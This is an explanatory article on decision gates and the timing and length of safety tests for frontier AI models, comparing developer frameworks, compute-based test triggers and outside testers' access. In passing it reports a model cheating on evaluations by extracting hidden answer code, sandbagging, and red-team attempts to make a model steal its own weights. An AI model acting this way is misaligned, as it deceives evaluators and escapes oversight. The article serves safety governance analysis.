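# Decision gates and the timing of safety tests in frontier AI development

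## What is a decision gate in the making of an AI model?

A decision gate is a point in a project where work stops until a named person or body has reviewed specified evidence and decided whether to continue. In artificial intelligence, decision gates apply chiefly to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers test them for abilities that could do severe harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. A gate requires someone to review the results before deciding whether work continues, when developers might otherwise not act on them.

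Where a gate is placed matters as much as how strict it is, because a model goes through many steps between the first experiments and public release, and most of them make something harder to undo.

### The life of one model

Researchers first train small models on modest hardware to compare designs and data, and use the results to predict how a far larger model would perform. The company uses that prediction to decide whether to pretrain the larger model, which ties up a large part of its computing power for months. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) points out that companies already do much planning and internal checking before such a run, and that only a few can manage one, once or twice a year.

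In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI said it had used more than 100,000 of them for its GPT-6 Astra model, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Pretraining produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. During training, the developer also saves copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, each of which is a working but unfinished model.

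In post-training, the next stage, developers refine the model on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks such as repairing a program or solving a maths problem. They typically alternate training with testing until the results meet their specification. The international report found that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage and from extra computing when the model is used, so the size of the pretraining run is no longer a sufficient guide to what the finished model can do.

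The first users are usually the developer's own staff, who run the model as a coding assistant or research agent. This stage, called internal deployment, can start well before any customer hears of the model. Limited access follows, perhaps for red-teamers (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses), trusted partners or a few customers under tight usage limits. General release opens the model to the public or to all paying customers. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers, while an "open-weight" release lets anyone download them. After release, developers continue to fine-tune the model and connect it to new tools. In practice, the stages overlap, and developers return to earlier ones.

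### Tests, thresholds and safety cases

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The methods differ greatly in cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed its member developers' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The survey starts with automated question sets, which evaluators use to compare a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe. A more demanding test checks whether the model can supply a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts think holds attackers back. The most realistic tests simulate much of an attack. For example, novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the steps of making a pathogen, some with the model's help and some without, and the evaluators compare success rates. Whatever the method, testers have to draw out the model's full ability,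 often by giving it tools and removing its trained refusals, because they could otherwise mistake a refusal for an inability.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training build a biological weapon. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared for *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Because a model can improve between tests, a developer may set a warning level somewhat below the threshold. The gap between the two is called a safety buffer.

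A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Beyond reporting test scores, the developer has to explain why they imply an acceptable risk. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the usual sequence, in which the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and the decision-makers receive it. In their sketch of a possible case, the objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the model causes an event with a thousand or more deaths, and the developer must write a new case once further training exceeds a tenth of the computation used in pretraining. They don't claim that such a case would be sound, and it is hard to see which current test could support a number that small. They also report the criticism that safety cases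 give false assurance, and concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well such cases work.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could also inform a decision to begin training, though at that point there is no system to test.

### The five parts of a gate

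A decision gate needs a trigger, a set of evidence, a standard for passing, someone who decides, and a default that applies if the evidence is missing. So a company can have tests, thresholds and safety cases without having a gate.

Suppose the developer of an invented model, Heron, wants its engineers to start using it as a coding agent. Before anyone outside the training team runs a Heron checkpoint, the evaluation team must deliver results from twenty hacking tasks, run with the model's refusals switched off. Heron passes if it completes no more than two. The head of security makes the decision, and the access system keeps every Heron checkpoint locked until she signs off.

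The trigger for a safety test must be an event that people can observe. If the rule only required testing "in good time", the training team could share a checkpoint with three colleagues, then with thirty, and nobody could say which day the test was due.

If the gate instead lacks evidence, the head of security still holds a meeting on the right day and hears a presentation from the people who built Heron, but she has only their confidence to go on when she signs.

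A missing standard is harder to notice. Heron completes seven tasks out of twenty. Since nobody fixed a number beforehand, the team now argues that the tasks were easier than they looked, or that a real attacker would need other skills too. They may be right, but they could have made the same argument if Heron had completed twelve. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers write down their methods and scoring criteria before an assessment begins to prevent this. The Forum also fairly cautions that evaluators often discover a test's flaws only while running it, so a standard set in advance could bind them to a bad measurement. One solution is to let the standard change only if the person who decides the gate signs off and the reason is recorded.

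If no one is named to make the decision, the results circulate by e-mail, each reader assumes someone else will object, and access opens on the planned date. According to the Forum, the people who make this decision typically have the authority to stop a deployment or a training run, and they formally accept any remaining risk.

The last part of a gate is its default, which is what happens if the test result isn't ready in time. Suppose the evaluators fall behind and the test software crashes, so there is no result by Monday. Heron stays where it is if the lock is in place, but with no default the engineers get access because it is Monday. Safety cases have a default built in, since Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Belfield would apply a similar rule to whole training runs, so that none goes ahead unless regulators can assure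 themselves that the risks are low enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a small working example. When the company's monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert, staff have thirty minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This default is weaker than Heron's because the activity continues unless someone steps in to stop it.

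### Where a gate can stand

The earliest position for a gate is **before pretraining**, when the developer can still reverse almost everything except its existing spending on chips and data centres. No weights exist for anyone to steal or misuse, and the company can shrink the run, filter the data or drop the plan. But the evidence has to come from forecasts, small experiments and earlier models, and the Frontier Model Forum calls the science of capability prediction "nascent". Belfield still favours assessing risk at this point, partly because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, when someone could already steal it.

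At a gate **during training**, a model already exists. The developer can stop, return to an earlier checkpoint, change the rewards or delete the weights, but cannot recover the computing time already used or any copy of the model that an intruder has taken. As METR observes, possessing a model with hazardous abilities is itself a risk if the security around its weights is poor. In RL training, the model may also be acting through software tools while it learns. If it gets from its test environment on to an outside network, returning to an earlier checkpoint will not repair the systems it has damaged. Tests at this point can also be falsely reassuring, since a model that has not yet been fine-tuned may do badly on a task that it will later manage.

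The next position is **before internal deployment**. For Astra, OpenAI used the word "gate" for a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader use inside the company. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, rather than what it can do.) According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also restricted use for a period before making Astra models more widely available to staff as coding agents. A company can withdraw a model from its employees, as OpenAI did when it paused internal deployment of a long-running model after a series of incidents and rebuilt the safeguards. Withdrawing the work the model has already done is harder, because someone has to find the code it wrote, which may be running in dozens of internal systems.

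The moment **before the model helps build its successor**, the next and more capable model, is a separate gate from general internal use. No launch marks this step, which happens as soon as an engineer asks the current model to write training code, generate practice problems or grade the new model's answers. Until then, the developer can keep the model out of that work while using it for everything else. Afterwards, switching off the older model does not remove its contribution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation, a method in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Whatever the student has learned is in its weights. To remove it, the developer would have to go back to a checkpoint from before the contribution, and would need records that show which checkpoint that was.

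The last gate comes **before general release**. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the company can later add filters, tighten usage limits or withdraw the model, but it cannot retrieve what users have already obtained. The Forum cautions that the ability to modify a deployment helps mainly with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm. Releasing a model's weights openly is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies. A release gate also comes too late to prevent problems during training or internal use. Because developers update released models, a decision made at launch covers a later version only if the gate has a trigger for updates.

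### Two generations at once

A developer can start work on its next model before releasing the current one. The table gives invented dates for Heron and its successor, Osprey.

| Date | Heron | Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Pretraining begins | No work yet |
| April 2027 | RL training begins | Small experiments begin |
| June 2027 | Engineers start using it internally | Engineers use Heron to write training code |
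| July 2027 | Limited access; tests for the release decision | Pretraining begins |
| August 2027 | General release | Pretraining continues |
| October 2027 | Update after further RL training | RL training begins |

In July, the evaluators are examining Heron while the company's largest cluster of chips is already training Osprey, using code that Heron helped write. If they find a dangerous ability in Heron, the head of security can hold Heron back, but she has no authority over Osprey unless the gate's rules cover it.

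OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026. After a security incident, it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger RL runs for future versions of Astra for longer. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and on 3 September, six days after restarting the large run, it released the model. The developer largely decides whether a "future version" is a successor or an update, and that decision determines whether a gate that applies only to "new models" covers it.

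## When do developers' own rules call for safety tests?

Each large developer sets its own testing rules in a published policy, usually called a frontier safety framework. In 2023 and 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a new round of tests whenever a model in training had grown by a set factor. They have since dropped those factors. Most tests now depend on a release date, a reporting calendar or someone's judgement that a model has become riskier. A developer can follow such a policy and still train a much more capable model before the next test is due.

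### The policies as they stand

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, centres on Risk Reports, in which the company describes how dangerous its models are, what safeguards they have and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, but it covers an internal model only if Anthropic has concluded that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in an earlier report. Each report also automatically covers any model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

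Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The second is when it determines that a model its staff are using poses significantly greater risks. In the second case it has thirty days to publish the analysis, by which time engineers may have worked with the model for weeks. The next Risk Report must judge whether decisions to release or use these models still seem reasonable. That review is useful, but the rule does not require Anthropic to withhold the model in the meantime.

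OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model at the lower level, High, needs safeguards before release. A model at the upper level, Critical, also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to halt further work until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models in internal use, but objects that the company generally doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

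A replacement for OpenAI's April 2025 framework is overdue. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was revising it. The April 2025 version still applied two weeks later, when OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyberattack capability, and the company does not appear to have published a new one since.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It deals mainly with models that customers can use, and covers internal models only in some cases, where a model might get round human oversight. Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests with warning levels set in advance. It then weighs the results with other evidence, such as findings from attacks by human experts, and reaches what it calls a "holistic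 judgment".

Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable one is due within a month. Lighter tests are optional, for instance when it releases an updated model.

On 18 November, OpenAI described a stricter sequence in *Managing frontier AI risk*, where a model needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from there to customers. This comes closer to a real gate than anything in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. But the web page describes current practice, and OpenAI's promise to record and justify material changes covers only the framework.

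Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) relies on regular early-warning tests, each with a safety buffer. It requires a safety case before the general release of a model that reaches a dangerous level, and before large-scale internal use of a model that could greatly speed up AI research. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) committed the company to halting development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta could not mitigate the risk. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) set numerical limits, including a requirement that a model answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries on subjects such as biological weapons. A numerical limit leaves less room for argument after a bad result, though this one measures refusals rather than ability.

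The table compares the policies by the positions where a gate can stand. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI it gives the 2025 editions.

| Policy | What sets off a test or review | Gates covered | Who decides | Can it halt training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 | Three to six months since the last report; release of a much more capable model; finding that an internal model is riskier | General release; internal use, mostly after the fact | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | In two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise if the company chooses |
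| OpenAI: *Preparedness Framework* 2 | Planned release; a large gain in capability, including in some internal agents | General release; some internal deployment; development at the Critical level | Company leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Yes, at the Critical level |
| OpenAI: *Frontier Governance Framework* | Planned deployment; grounds to think an earlier assessment no longer holds | General release; internal deployment in some cases | OpenAI's management, with board oversight | Continued development requires acceptable risk, but no fixed point forces a stop |
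| Google DeepMind: *Frontier Safety Framework* 3 | Regular early-warning tests | General release; some large-scale internal deployment | Internal governance councils | Case by case, through a response plan |
| Meta: *Frontier AI Framework* | Risk assessment during development and before release | Training; general release | Senior managers | Yes, if a critical risk cannot be mitigated |
| xAI: *Risk Management Framework* | Planned deployment | General release | Staff who "own" each risk | The numerical limits apply to deployment |

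Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires a test before pretraining, or a separate one before a model starts work on its successor.

### Tests by growth in compute

The early rules called for tests during training, based on increases in effective compute, which is the computation spent on training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same hardware. OpenAI planned in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to run its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase, and every three months to catch improvements made after pretraining. Google DeepMind aimed in May 2024 to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning.

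How often such a rule produces a test depends on how fast effective compute grows. Suppose it grows g-fold a year. After t years it has multiplied by g^t, and a test falls due when this reaches the factor k that the rule specifies. Solving g^t = k gives the time between tests in years:

t = ln k / ln g

With k = 4 and growth of 15 times a year, t is 1.386 / 2.708 = 0.51 years, or about 6.1 months. At 30 times a year, it is 4.9 months. The next table gives the interval in months for all three early factors.

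| Rule | Growth of 9× a year | 15× | 30× | 81× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test at every 2× | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Test at every 4× | 7.6 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| Test at every 6× | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.3 | 4.9 |

The rates of 15 and 30 are illustrations, but 9 and 81 come from an example in Anthropic's current policy, in which computation and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81.

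Under a rule of this kind, faster growth brings the next test forward, which does not happen under a calendar rule. The effect is modest, since doubling the growth factor from 15 to 30 shortens the time needed for a fourfold increase by a fifth.

### How wide the buffer has to be

The safety buffer has to cover all the growth that can happen before anyone acts on the next result.

Call the buffer b, also measured as a factor of effective compute. A model that has just passed may grow by k before the next test begins. If training continues while the evaluators work and the managers decide, it grows further during that delay, which we can call d years. The buffer is wide enough only if

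b ≥ k × g^d

Anthropic's first policy combined a fourfold testing interval with a sixfold buffer, which left a factor of 1.5 for growth during the delay. A model growing 15-fold a year uses up that margin in 1.8 months, and one growing 30-fold a year does so in 1.4 months. If the tests and the decision took two months, the buffer would have to be 6.3 at 15-fold growth and 7.1 at 30-fold growth. The developer could avoid the problem by stopping training until it had the result.

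To apply the formula and show that a model is a factor of six away from danger, evaluators have to predict how a model with six times the effective compute would score on the same tasks. They don't yet know how to do this reliably.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and described where it had fallen short (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The most recent round of tests had also finished three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk.

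Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the time limit for improvements after pretraining from three months to six. It also replaced the fixed buffer with an informal estimate of how further scaling would affect the results. Anthropic explained that the three-month cycle had led its teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods.

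That is a fair reason, because a hurried test can miss an ability that a slower one would find. But the two changes worked against each other. Over six months, effective compute grows by the square root of its annual growth factor, so it grows 3-fold if the annual growth is 9-fold and 9-fold if it is 81-fold. If annual growth is above 36-fold, the growth during a six-month wait exceeds the old sixfold buffer. The three-day delay hardly mattered by comparison.

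While the fourfold trigger was in force, a test would come sooner than that if the growth showed up in Anthropic's measure of effective compute. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole arrangement with Risk Reports. OpenAI had already made deployment its main trigger in 2025, and Google DeepMind had moved to regular tests with no stated growth factor.

### Progress that compute does not register

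There was a good case for dropping the compute trigger, because a model can become more capable with little or no additional training. Suppose Heron, the invented model from the previous section, took 100 units of computation to pretrain and another 20 for reinforcement learning. The total has grown by a factor of 1.2, so a rule that requires a test when computation grows fourfold would not apply. But during those 20 units, Heron may have gone from answering questions about network security to planning and carrying out a break-in. If an engineer then gives it a tool for running programs and reading their output, Heron becomes more capable again without further training.

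In theory, effective compute should capture these gains. If the improved Heron performs as well as an older kind of model would after 500 units of training, its effective compute has grown fivefold and a test is due. But the developer can only make that comparison by measuring what Heron can do, so it has to test the model to find out whether a test is due. OpenAI's current rule has a similar weakness. The company must update a model report under the European rules once it has reasonable grounds to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds, but without new tests it may not have those grounds.

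The best evidence that progress can outpace growth in computation comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which researchers with access to confidential data examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster scaling of training compute had not caused the acceleration, and they attributed most of it to AI.

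If Anthropic had still counted raw computation, it would have tested no more often than before, while its models improved almost twice as much between tests. The newspaper also describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, so all three could fall within a single six-month reporting period.

Outsiders can't fully check these findings. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to verify. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

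A fixed schedule is still a poor substitute, because six months is a long time at 81-fold growth, whatever the cause. A combined rule would require a test after a set time, a set amount of training of any kind, or a jump on a cheap automated benchmark, whichever came first. The early frameworks had rough versions of the first two triggers. The third would need frequent small tests, which OpenAI's optional "light touch" evaluations could provide if the company made them compulsory.

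### What outside graders found

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, they gave quotations from the policy, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practice found anywhere among its peers would score 54% overall, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes how companies define acceptable risk and the thresholds that follow from it. The equivalent score for governance was 75%, so copying from one another would help companies less with thresholds than with governance.

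Several of the findings concern who can stop a project and when. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Some commitments also weakened between versions without a clear justification.

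These grades measure what companies promise, as the researchers acknowledge, so a company that tests constantly scores badly if it commits to little in writing, and one that promises a great deal scores well even if it delivers none of it. The scoring also involves judgement, and the standard comes from earlier work by one of the co-authors and others. The grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so its 34% is for a version no longer in force. I would trust the median more than the ranking, because wording could easily account for a difference of a few points between two companies, but a median of 18% is hard to explain that way.

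### The dropped pledge to pause

The most important change in Anthropic's policy was in how the company must respond to a bad result. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contained an unconditional pledge (Anthropic, 2026).

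The policy now lists the plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do, and separately lists stricter measures that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. The company admits that this "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It also says it no longer lists the exact safeguards that each future level would require because such lists had proved too rigid.

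Two commitments to delay remain, and both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.
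- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

In any other case, the company may still pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so. This option is much weaker than a duty to pause, since a company always has it.

But a pledge to stop matters most when a developer has the most to lose by stopping, which is when a rival is close behind. The new wording leaves that case to discretion. Stelling and colleagues had already warned, about frameworks in general, that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry. OpenAI has a similar provision. When its framework came out in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Clauses like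 these let each company wait for another to show restraint first.

Anthropic's argument still has force against a long pause, although OpenAI's two-week pause before Astra suggests that developers can manage a short one. A pause under the old pledge would have lasted until the safeguards existed, and nobody knows whether that would have taken a month or several years. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), written in November by Anthropic's chief executive, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he asked for legislation to slow the whole industry.

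The new policy also requires wider approval if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must then get the Risk Report approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose the board. Anthropic must also publish an analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals.

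In place of the pledge, Anthropic sets itself public safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, under one of these goals, the company finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Goals like this can lead a company to do safety work sooner, but they don't specify when it should stop training.

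The November threshold decision shows how much now depends on judgement. Anthropic treats the automated-research threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. It has revised the wording several times, most recently on 8 July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

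Five days after that review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's stock-market filing of 10 November, in which it based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think that model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but the difference matters because the commitments to delay apply only to a model that Anthropic has or will imminently have, and only if it also has the required evidence about its competitors. OpenAI is publicly aiming for an automated researcher of its own by March 2028, so Anthropic could struggle to show that no rival will soon catch up.

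## How long do the tests get, and what do short ones miss?

The launch date often determines how long a safety test can last. Outside testers of recent frontier models have mostly had between three days and three weeks. They can find obvious weaknesses in that time, but they often can't build a new test or repeat one that went wrong. The published figures are hard to compare because developers and testers count the days differently.

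Suppose an outside laboratory gets access to Heron, the invented model from the earlier sections, on 2 August, four weeks before its release on 30 August. The laboratory's findings are due on 23 August so that managers have time to read them, which leaves three weeks for testing. On 16 August the developer replaces the model with the final checkpoint, so the laboratory tests that version for only one week. The developer could truthfully give the testing time as four weeks, three weeks or one. If it then changes Heron's safety filters on 25 August, nobody outside the company has tested the version customers will get.

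### Testing times since GPT-4

Every row of the table except the last two comes from a list of published testing times in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled the list with the help of an AI model and checked only some of the entries by hand. The list omits models with undisclosed testing times, so it may not be typical of the industry. METR (2026) published the details for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the figure for GPT-6 Astra comes second-hand from the software company MindStudio.

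The testers include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

| Model and release | Tester | Access before release | Working time | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | About 7 months, from the start of recruitment | Not stated | Not stated |
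| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days | Not stated |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week | Not stated |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or three weeks | Not stated |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | Not stated |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Under a week | Early snapshot |
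| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days | Not stated |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated | Final checkpoint |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | About 3 days | Not stated |

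For o3, OpenAI gave fifteen days and METR three weeks, which agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

GPT-4 had by far the longest testing period before release, but the periods since then have not shortened steadily. METR had six days to test o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks to test GPT-5 a year later. The two shortest periods in the table are from 2026.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people, including OpenAI staff and outside testers, who said they had "just days" for the work. In City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one tester argues that the company should be growing more cautious, not less.

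The newspaper compared those few days with six months for GPT-4. But the six months covered all internal use and safety testing, while the few days were the time individual testers had. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) compare the same six months with METR's three weeks on GPT-5, and acknowledge in a note that OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. METR also had about three weeks with o3, the model the newspaper's story was mainly about. Testing has very probably become shorter since GPT-4, but we can't tell by how much from the public figures.

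Testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months, according to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI's Safety Gamble*, a brief summary of the Financial Times article. If that is right, every outside test in the table since the start of 2025 would have been too short to find them.

### Where the time goes

Evaluators first have to set up the test. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, for example, they have to build a mock network, connect the model to software tools and check that the scoring works. They can reuse much of this for the next model, and developers can help, as OpenAI did by giving METR a set-up guide for its coding tools. But a new kind of ability needs a new test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or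 less usually can't design a new test, or even rerun one that failed.

Evaluators may then fine-tune the model on specialised material to see how useful it could become to a determined attacker. This requires custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but for no newer model.

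Running the test can be quick. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that comparisons based on automated question sets take days, and automation has helped most with this step. A closer examination of one dangerous skill takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results raise questions.

Trials that compare novices with and without the model's help are much harder to speed up. They need enough participants for a meaningful comparison, and automated marking doesn't shorten the time a novice takes to work through a laboratory procedure. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests running them periodically rather than for every release. Anthropic ran one on a virology task with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. The trial compared people using a version of the model without refusals, people using the older Claude Opus 4.6,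 and people with no AI help.

Evaluators also have to check for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. They can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, or look for signs of sandbagging in its internal calculations. A suspicious result can require a new experiment. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second two days later. It expected that the experiments it wanted to run would take a significant amount of time, and it gave no formal assessment.

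The analysis can fail even when the testing goes smoothly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them. METR considered none of the three figures robust, even though it had the final checkpoint and the unedited chain of thought. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

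AI can speed up some of the reading, but people still have to decide what an odd result means. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise several hundred thousand records of Mythos Preview's behaviour in training, and researchers then reviewed the summaries.

Evaluators then have to write the report and get it approved. METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the launch. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's text. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information.

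### Anthropic's 24-hour review

With earlier models, Anthropic let its staff start using them as soon as the tests run during training looked satisfactory. Mythos Preview improved so quickly in training that the company added a 24-hour period in which only a small group could use the first deployable version. During that period, Anthropic kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer. Anthropic describes this in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model.

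A team from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen checks in parallel. An automated auditor put the model through simulated situations, and in some of them the team artificially suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The team also replayed a week of real coding requests from Anthropic's staff, looked for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and measured how well the model could reason without writing anything down. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

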